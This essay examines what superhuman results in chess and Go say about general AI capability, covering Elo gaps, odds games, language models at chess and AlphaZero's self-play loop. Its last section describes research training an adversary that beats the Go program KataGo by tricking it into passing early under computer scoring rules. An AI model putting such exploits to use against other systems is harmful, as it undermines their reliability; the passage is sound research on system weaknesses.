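# What superhuman AI results in games, protein science and programming show about general capability

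## What superhuman results are said to show

A computer program is superhuman at a defined task when it does better than the best humans under stated conditions. The best-known early example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Other artificial intelligence (AI) systems have since outplayed the best humans at Go and poker, predicted protein structures far better than earlier methods, and won programming contests. Few researchers dispute these results, but there is disagreement about what they imply for work such as treating patients or choosing a research question, where no fixed rules define success and the outcome may not be known for years.

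### Why games might mislead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that superhuman results imply rather little about general capability in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. One passage is headed "Games provide misleading intuitions about the possibility of superintelligence". Superintelligence here means, roughly, AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas.

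Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines beat humans at chess by such a wide margin because the game rewards long chains of exact calculation at high speed, and humans are slow. For the same reason, a human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But most work, they argue, needs neither high-speed sequential calculation nor fast reactions. Where a job does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a tightly limited automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. They therefore expect to find relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI outperforms humans by as much as it does in chess.

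Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason concerns irreducible error, the error that remains for any predictor because the outcome is partly random. For example, nobody can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. They think that many important tasks contain a lot of irreducible error and that humans already perform close to the limit it sets. They name forecasting and persuasion as two such tasks, so critics can test the claim.

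In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research). He argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". The slide only lists these categories, but his later keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), helps explain them. Medical research is slow because clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and thinking in a laboratory can't replace them. His example of a limit in the task itself is weather prediction, because chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already about as good at them as anyone could be.

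Mathematics gives a reason to expect a limit on weather forecasting, but this example is a poor guide to where the limit lies in other tasks. No comparable theory determines how good a novel or a legal brief could be, so calling a limit on writing "intrinsic" is closer to a guess.

### Why the human level might be nothing special

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that irreducible error exists, but it sees no reason to place the limit at the human level and doubts that there is a single human level. Talent is long-tailed, so the best performer in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. People hail each champion as the limit of human potential until another comes along, and better tools and methods then raise performance further.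 The group compares declaring the current leader unbeatable even in principle to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles per hour and taking that for the speed of light. Evolution also gives no reason to expect human performance to coincide with the limit, since nothing on the African savanna selected for the best possible forecasting ability.

This works well against the claim that the best human performance so far is the best possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor's position requires only that the remaining gap be small. A long tail of talent is compatible with a small gap, just as sprinters keep breaking records by hundredths of a second. The comparison with light shows that a gap can be enormous, but not whether it is enormous in law or diplomacy. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example, where the room for improvement may not be large.

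What divides the two camps is therefore an estimate of headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. In chess, engines have given a lower bound on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), put the strongest chess program of 2024 at an Elo rating of 3643 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, at 2882. Elo ratings turn a difference *d* into an expected score for the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win:

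expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 761, the formula gives 98.8%. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the two ratings come from separate lists, one of programs and one of people, but the gap is clearly large. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

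Nobody could have measured the headroom above human play by watching grandmasters. That headroom can also be uneven within a single game. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017, rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. Human players had apparently already worked out much of good opening play.

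A later reply, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), disputes the diagnosis itself. Machines have surpassed people at predicting protein structures and have produced new mathematical proofs, though neither task is a contest of speed. On this view, people in those fields had reached a human limit and mistaken it for a limit of the task. This is probably the more damaging objection, because it uses cases from outside games. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these limits were also computational, in the broad sense that people can't hold or search enough material. But the more broadly they define that category, the harder it is to argue that few tasks belong in it.

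The same reply also objects to a claim that frames the games passage, that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is nearly true by construction, since a person can always copy the machine's answer, so any improvement in the AI also improves the pair. The informative question is whether the person adds anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess the person adds almost nothing.

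### Four separate conclusions

Arguments from superhuman results often run together four conclusions that need different evidence:

- (a) Human skill is not the ceiling in that domain.
- (b) The training method works in other domains.
- (c) The same system is capable in other domains.
- (d) The system could have large effects in the world.

A pocket calculator shows that superhuman skill in one domain need not bring general capability or an effect on the world. It multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person, so human skill is not the ceiling in arithmetic. This tells us nothing about other domains, because engineers built the rules of arithmetic into the circuits and there was no training method to apply elsewhere. The calculator cannot play noughts and crosses, and it has no effect unless someone uses it. Machine arithmetic changed the world through people who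 designed computers around it and found uses for them.

AlphaZero supports a stronger conclusion about method. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, given little more than a description of a game and enough computing power, it can learn to play games such as chess better than any human. The same procedure worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But AlphaZero had to be trained separately for each game, because its skill in one did not carry over to another. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes it as narrow for this reason, and classes its predecessor AlphaGo the same way because it could not apply its mastery of Go to similar games. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method will spread as readily to consequential work that can't be simulated easily, and their main example is self-driving cars.

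In people, one skill is usually good evidence of others. Someone who passes a bar exam can probably also read a contract and follow a client's story. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) explains that this inference is weaker for machines, because the correlations between exam performance and other abilities in humans need not hold in an AI system. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, matched or beat typical human results on the bar exam, but this did not show that it could practise law at the same level.

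Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to modify one's environment. A program could beat all of humanity at chess without changing anything outside the game. *ai is not normal technology* gives the critics' best response, which is that intelligence has historically gone along with power. The most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI system with goals could do the same. This is a reason to worry about a system with wide abilities, but it doesn't make a superhuman chess program more significant.

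### Superhuman compared with whom

Whether an AI result counts as "superhuman" can depend on whom the AI is compared with. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* lists four things people may mean by the word: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than humanity's entire collective ability. The comparison can also be with a team, or with a person using a calculator or search engine. For forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor use trained humans as the standard, particularly teams with simple automated tools, which are much harder to beat than a lone expert.

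Atari video games show how much turns on this. Researchers commonly scored game-playing programs on a scale where 0% was random play and 100% was a fixed human baseline:

normalised score = 100% × (program − random) / (human baseline − random)

A program called Rainbow scored well above the human baseline on Atari games but far below the best humans. On a scale based on that baseline, its median score across the games was 200% and its mean was 800%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale, where they had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The baseline was close to a beginner's score, so beating it does not show that a program is superhuman.

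Language tests had a similar problem. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language systems had overtaken people on standard benchmarks, and found faults in the test data, the scoring and the human comparisons that often favoured the machines. It concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but that the same faults also prevented anyone from showing that humans were still better.

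A narrow system, such as a chess engine, is built or trained for a single task. A general model, such as a large language model, is one trained model that people use for many kinds of task. General capability is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including ones the system was not trained for, and a general model may have more or less of it. Morris and colleagues drew up a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. Its top performance level requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. The grid lists AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure system AlphaFold at that level as narrow systems. The entry for general systems at the same level read "not yet achieved".

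That gap matters for the clearest step-by-step version of the optimistic inference, Google DeepMind's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* first offers superhuman results as proof of concept that human ability is not a ceiling on some tasks. It then cites a trend towards more general systems and expects superhuman ability to emerge on more and more tasks. Finally, it reports that a search found no principled arguments that AI progress will stop at the level of the best humans. The researchers call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

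The middle step of the argument is weak. When they wrote, the superhuman results came mostly from narrow systems, and they judged general models to be still well below human experts on many tasks. Strength and breadth had each been growing, but in different systems. A general model that beats the best humans at something hard would be evidence of both in one system.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would drop the word "general" and instead measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. They say that humans are specialists in what evolution required of them and feel general only because they can't see their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputes this, arguing that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has such resources. Whoever is right,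 their proposal helps in one respect, because it is hard to tell from a score on a finished task how much training went into it.

### What to ask of each case

Four questions help decide which conclusions a result supports. The first is what gave the system feedback, and how much time and money that feedback took. Some systems can get quick, inexpensive and reliable feedback many times over, often from a checker, a procedure that scores an attempt automatically, such as the rules of a game or a set of program tests. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result at once, while a drug developer may wait a decade for one answer. Narayanan said in his 2026 keynote that AI remained much better at tasks whose results someone can verify. If training depends on feedback like the chess program's, then success at chess is weak evidence about work that lacks it.

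The clarity of the objective also matters. Clear objectives often come with feedback that is easy to get, but not always. A clinical trial may have a precise objective and very expensive feedback. A social media feed gets instant feedback from every click, but people disagree about what a good feed would be. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in legal work, sorting requests by area of law has clear correct answers, whereas reasonable lawyers can disagree about the strategy of a filing.

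How general the system was determines whether the result concerns one specialised machine or a model that people also use for other things. The remaining question is what carried over, and the answer is easy to overstate. Transfer means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If engineers train the same algorithm from scratch on a second game and it wins again, they have shown that the algorithm can learn more than one game. To show transfer, they would have to find that practice at the first game made the program better at the second.

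## Chess: fast search and the limits of human play

Chess is the easiest case to describe. The objective is checkmate, a program can check with very little computation whether a move is legal and who has won, and the machine that first beat the world champion could only play chess. It is harder to say which human limits the machines overcame.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that plays or analyses chess. As Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026), the classic design combines a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it in 1997.

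The engine generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each of them, its own answers to those, and so on, which produces a game tree. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead for each side gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. The engine can't follow them all to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and evaluates the positions there, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). It then works back to the current position, keeping the highest value among the available moves when it is the engine's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, because a good opponent will choose whatever is worst for the engine. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

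The engine can skip much of the tree. Suppose it has established that move A leaves it 30 centipawns ahead against the best reply. If the first reply it tries to move B wins the engine's queen, it can drop B without examining the other replies, since the opponent would pick this one or a stronger one. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as searching the whole tree to that depth. If the engine tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions, so it can look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time.

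Deep Blue combined alpha-beta pruning with a complex, hand-written evaluation function, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen describe in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). The rules in such functions ranged from counting a knight as three pawns to subtler points about where a rook belongs, according to *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). Deep Blue therefore depended much less on training than later systems did. A chess program can also work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. Few jobs allow such exact prediction, which is a separate advantage from having a quick score.

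Stockfish, a free engine that is among the strongest today, kept its search but changed how it evaluates positions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) described Stockfish's evaluation function as a set of rules from human experts. Its developers have since moved to a neural network, a function with many internal numbers that are adjusted during training to fit examples. The network has to be small because Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that almost all modern engines now evaluate positions with a neural network, following AlphaZero.

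### What people expected

In 1968 David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster), bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. *ai is not normal technology* compares the bet with later, less cautious statements. Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and beat them all. Before his first match with Deep Blue, in 1996, he turned down IBM's offer to split the prize money 60–40. Levy predicted that Kasparov would win all six games and said "I'd stake my life on it". Kasparov won 4–2, but he lost the rematch in 1997. He recalled his attitude at the rematch as "It's just a machine. Machines are stupid."

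Levy's bet had an end date, and he won it. His 1996 prediction named the right winner but misjudged the trend, because the machine took two points from the world champion and so was already close to his level. A long record of human wins is weak evidence that humans will keep winning when the machines keep improving.

Deep Blue won in 1997 with fast search and hand-written chess knowledge. Neither made it capable of anything else, so its victory was poor evidence of general capability. A common verdict afterward was that chess had needed only brute force, and that a truly intelligent computer would have to master Go or language. That verdict was partly right, although *ai is not normal technology* calls it moving the goalposts.

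Computers' success at chess was surprising because critics had argued for decades that they would never match the best players, since human intelligence was special. Computers succeeded through calculation at a task that people thought required insight. This is a reason to be careful about claiming that a task requires a particular human ability.

Brute force is also a poor description of later engines. Search alone can't determine whether a quiet position is good, and much of the progress since Deep Blue has come from evaluating such positions better. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Although the training of its neural network could be called brute force, the network plays at a near-superhuman level without any search, according to Bhaskar and colleagues.

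### How large the gap is

Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best engines above 3600, at least 718 points ahead of Carlsen's record of 2882. For a gap of 718 the Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−718/400)) ≈ 1 / 1.016 ≈ 0.98

This means about 98 points from 100 games. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* mentions a newer record rating for Stockfish, above 3700. The extra 100 rating points raise the expected score only from 98.4% to 99.1%, so the two engines would be hard to tell apart by their results against humans.

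The calculation treats human and engine ratings as one scale, but they are separate scales. Elo ratings compare players who meet each other or share opponents, and engines mostly play other engines, while people mostly play other people. Adding 200 points to the rating of every engine on a list would not change any predicted result between those engines. Human rating scales also differ from one another. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) converts one program's results in fast games to about 2582 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and about 3036 on Chess.com's blitz scale.

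Draws reduce the rating differences between players. A player who wins 10 games out of 100 and draws the other 90 scores only 55%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 35 points. Very strong players draw more of their games with each other, so rating differences near the top can be small even when one player consistently understands the game better.

### Starting without a piece

Odds games avoid part of this problem because the engine plays people directly. The engine starts without one of its pieces, and the handicap at which both sides score equally shows how much material its better play is worth.

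In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against an ordinary Leela network that started without a knight. By December Leela had a network trained specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, won one game against it, lost six and drew seven.

*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, describes two later matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Kaufman runs the odds programs on his home computers. He also wrote Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which covers slow games, and an account of the 2026 challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight.

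| Leela's handicap | Human opponents | Time for each human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 22 of 31 (71%) |
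| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes + 1 second | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Xiong was the only player with a winning score in the queen-for-knight challenge. More than ten other titled players, including several grandmasters, scored below 50%. Few chess teachers would have believed this, since losing a queen for a knight is normally a reason to resign.

Leela performs worse at odds when its human opponents have more time. At rook odds it performed at about 2909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters, but at about 2321 against the Jerusalem players, who had 90 minutes each. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400 at rook odds, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. He had only 31 slow games at rook odds, so the 2321 figure is uncertain by more than 100 points either way, and many of the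 players were teenagers whose official ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

An earlier match suggests that a rating of 2600 was too high for the Leela of that time. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against Leela at knight odds. Benjamin, rated 2473, led 4–3 with one game left, according to a post by Kaufman that Blass quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

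Leela's success at odds also depends on human mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the usual search method, Leela's odds play improved only up to about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, its play began to resemble normal engine play, which is weaker at odds. This is probably because a deep search evaluates each move against the opponent's best replies. A position without a queen is lost against perfect replies, so the search does little to favour moves that a person would find difficult. A modified search method added 150 points against people online.

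An engine's better play can make up for a missing rook against most masters, even when they have time to think. But it works by giving opponents chances to go wrong, so it is less effective against players with the skill and time to avoid mistakes. Everyone who beat Leela in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

### Was speed the difference?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans lost to computers at chess because the game rewards fast, exact calculation and people are slow. The odds games partly support this. Kaufman estimates that humans play about 600 points better in 90-minute games than in three-minute games, and notes that most of the Jerusalem losses came from tactics that masters can usually find with enough time.

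But slowness can't be the whole explanation. The Jerusalem players had an extra rook and far more time than Leela, yet they lost more games than they won. Leela moved at blitz speed while playing up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Against Benjamin, Leela's developers limited it to 20,000 positions a move, whereas Stockfish examines millions a second. And without search, Leela's network is still very good at judging a position, though it doesn't calculate sequences of moves in the ordinary sense.

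The improvement in human play also suggests that earlier champions lacked knowledge as well as speed. Stafford describes a 2020 study by Strittmatter and colleagues that compared 125 years of tournament moves with Stockfish's choices. The share of matching moves had long been rising, and it began to rise faster with players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn from strong engines at home. Human brains did not speed up over those years, but more players and better training may explain some of the gain.

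Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a neural network stores the results of an enormous amount of fast computation done during training. This is true, but it makes their claim about accumulated experience rather than quick thinking. Far more jobs depend on experience than on thousands of exact calculations a second, so chess would be less of a special case than they suggest, provided that a machine can get the experience easily.

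### When the human stopped helping

They also claim that AI should be compared with a person using AI. An early example is "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. Kasparov developed it after his defeat. According to *ai is not normal technology*, he argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer alone, but the human had become useless by about 2013. The essay gives no match results for that date, so the year is only approximate.

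If this estimate is roughly right, people could still add something to a machine's play for about 16 years after a machine beat the world champion. During that period, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer was informative, because a person and a machine together could play better than either alone.

To help an engine, a person must spot its mistakes and be right more often than wrong when overruling it. Engines do make mistakes. In a puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate, because 92.5% of the search went to a single other move. But a player who overrules the engine whenever a move looks odd will usually make its play worse, and a second engine is probably a better check than a person.

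In chess, the only task is choosing moves, and the engine has all the relevant information. In other work, people may also decide what the goal is or have information that the machine lacks. They could therefore keep contributing for much longer than 16 years. The chess history shows that the advantage of a human-machine team can end, but it doesn't predict when that will happen in other fields.

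### General language models at the board

Testing language models at chess helps show how far general and narrow skill go together, since they can do things Stockfish can't, such as write a letter. The early results were strange. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model built to continue English text, could beat him, while the more capable GPT-4 couldn't get through a game without illegal moves. Various language models won no games when Maxim Saplin set them against an opponent that picked legal moves at random.

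*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test with 44 models. Only models trained to reason at length before answering scored above 50% against the random player. The strongest model rated against an adjustable engine was OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, with an Elo of about 758. In August 2025, o3 also won the first exhibition tournament at Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind supports. The organisers estimated its human rating at 1686, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). The two ratings differ by more than 900 points, and the tests used different prompts, settings and rating scales, so a single rating is weak evidence of how well a model plays.

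The models have improved since then. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena chess table in February 2026, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and give the median grandmaster's blitz rating on the website Lichess as 2730. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the language models on chessbenchllm, a small online leaderboard, but has played only 13 games. Its rating is 2243 on a scale for slower games, or very roughly 2130 on the FIDE scale. GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 there, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643, still slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard's author expects all these models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

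The best general models therefore play like strong amateurs. They would beat most people who know the rules, but they are hundreds of rating points below grandmasters and, as far as the scales can be compared, more than 1,000 below Stockfish. Results on puzzles were similar. In December 2025, every leading model found the right move in fewer than 40% of the positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), while the best two of five human players solved 75% of a sample.

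Much smaller models do better when trained for chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a Llama language model trained on the game. Bhaskar and colleagues reached 2697 with QUEEN, which joins a small language model to Leela's network. QUEEN is about a thousandth the size of the leading general models, measured in parameters. It can also explain its moves in words, but most of its chess knowledge comes from Leela's network, which already played well.

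General-purpose language models still play chess much worse than specialized engines, though the gap has narrowed. In about two years, they went from failing to beat an opponent that moves at random to playing like strong amateurs. This improvement can't be counted as transfer from better general reasoning, because outsiders don't know how much chess the companies included in training. The tests also didn't let the models consult an engine. A general model that could run Stockfish would immediately play superhuman chess, as would a person using Stockfish on a phone.

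## Go: learning by self-play

The design behind Deep Blue, fast search with a hand-written evaluation function, worked badly at Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player removes an opposing group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A player chooses from about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective on computer Go. Evaluating a position is even harder. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but Go stones all have the same value, and the score depends on which groups will survive.

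In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many quick random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. Programs reached the level of strong amateurs this way, but they beat top professionals only with a four-stone head start. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a win on even terms might take another ten years, but it took about a year and a half. Plaat recalls that other specialists also expected a long wait, because progress had stalled for years. They were probably judging by the methods they knew, but the gain came from adding neural networks.

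DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and used two networks to guide it. One learned to predict which move a human would choose by training on 30 million positions from strong players' games. The other learned to predict the winner by training on millions of games of self-play, in which AlphaGo played against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a three-time European champion. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, studied those games, judged that AlphaGo played at the level of a top amateur, and predicted that he would beat it easily. AlphaGo trained for another five months and beat him 4–1 in March 2016.

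The most famous moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers found AlphaGo had estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would. AlphaGo chose the move anyway, despite its training on human games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) takes such moves as evidence that systems trained on rewards can produce new knowledge. But Lee's best-remembered move, in the game he won, had the same 1-in-10,000 estimate, so people could play rare and brilliant moves too.

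### The training loop

AlphaGo had started from human games, which left open how much it owed to them. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. After three days of self-play it beat the older version 100–0, according to SMARTmania. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the next version, AlphaZero, whose training loop is nearly the same:

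1. A neural network takes a position as input. It gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its internal numbers start out random, so the first outputs are worthless.
2. A tree search tries out continuations. It favours moves with a high probability from the network, moves that have led to good estimates and moves that it has rarely tried. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new, usually better set of probabilities, π.
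3. The program picks a move using π, then repeats the process for the other side until the game ends.
4. The rules of the game determine the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that, in the positions from these games, *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*. The updated network then plays the next games.

The adjustment makes the following quantity smaller, with the sum running over all moves:

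loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The last term discourages large values of the network's internal numbers, θ. To illustrate the other two terms with invented numbers, suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search spends 20%, 70% and 10% of its effort on them. The middle term is about 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network learned to give the same percentages as the search. If the network also estimated the result at +0.4 and the player lost, the first term would show a large error of (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96.

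Much of the network's training signal comes from the search. A win or loss doesn't show which moves were good, but the search supplies a target for every move. The network learns to predict the search's results without running it, and the next search starts from those better predictions. A network trained this way can become very strong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, judge that the network of KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by a similar loop, is competitive with top professionals even without search.

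### What the loop needs

The loop depends on exact rules, which the search uses to look ahead. It also needs a simulator that uses only computing time, an indisputable winner, and an enormous number of games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's chess training at about 20 million games in four hours and 44 million in nine, or more than 1,300 games a second. A person playing one-hour games nonstop would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million.

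Getting feedback from one game took little computation, but the whole training run took a lot. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years on one chip, so the short training time reflects the amount of hardware as much as the speed of learning.

Programmers changed the task of playing Go slightly so that a machine could score it. Human players usually finish a game by agreeing which of the remaining stones are dead. A program can't rely on such an agreement, so programmers either make it play on until the dead stones are gone or adopt a rule that scores the board exactly as it stands.

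### One algorithm, separate networks

Silver and colleagues trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go, but kept the algorithm, the network design and nearly all the settings the same.

| Game | Program overtaken in training | Time taken | Result of a 100-game match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
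| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

The version of AlphaGo Zero in this match had trained for three days. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer, so the match doesn't show that AlphaZero is better than the strongest version. AlphaZero's opponents were all programs, and it counts as superhuman because it beat programs that already played better than people.

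Go suits this kind of network unusually well because its rules are the same all over the board and don't change when the board is rotated. The method also worked in chess and shogi, which lack those symmetries, and this strengthens the case that it works for board games in general. But programmers still had to encode each game's board and moves by hand.

Skill can be narrow even within Go, where training on one board size can weaken play on another. KataGo's developers spent months training one network for the small 9×9 board. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that this network has become worse on the full board and seems to have forgotten some standard opening sequences.

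A general system can use a narrow one to play Go, as it can use Stockfish to play chess. At an event in March 2026, AI agents from the Korean company Enhans followed spoken instructions from Lee Sedol and built a Go program around an existing open-source engine in about 20 minutes. The agents' own skill was in finding and assembling software. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* reports that Lee thought the program played better than the AlphaGo he had faced.

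*Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that runs the same loop without giving the search the game's rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the board after each move it considers. MuZero's search instead uses a learned model, which turns the position into an internal summary, predicts how each move would change that summary, and estimates from it which moves are good and who will win. Training fits these predictions to what happens in the games MuZero plays.

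MuZero planned its moves without being given the rules, though its practice games still took place in a simulator that enforced them and reported the result. Its success weakens the objection that such methods work only where programmers can write down exactly how the world responds to each action. The program still needs a task it can try millions of times, with a score for each attempt. That score can come from outside games, as with DeepMind's later AlphaProof, which used a proof verifier.

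### How far ahead the programs are

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start and won 2–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts the head start at about 18.5 points. Some analysts had suggested before the match that a human might need six stones. Shin said that nobody could currently beat AI on even terms, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports.

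Three games are too few to show how large the gap is. A player with a 30% chance in each game would win such a match about one time in five, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The conditions also favoured him. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. Shin noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. Leela became much better at odds chess after special training, so KataGo might also do better if its developers trained it to set problems for a human who starts ahead.

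Still, the result suggests that the best human is closer to the best program than many had thought. Part of the reason may be that professionals have spent a decade studying with AI. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-ranked professional, thought that without that study, winning would have been difficult even with three stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game Shin made no mistakes in an opening sequence of more than 50 moves, of a kind that AI had introduced.

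### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues beat KataGo in a very different way. They changed the self-play loop to train an adversary, a program meant only to defeat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It began with random play and would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, so the researchers trained it first against early versions, then later ones, and finally opponents that searched more.

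The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stones still stood inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead, but under the computer rules KataGo did not score territory that contained them. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

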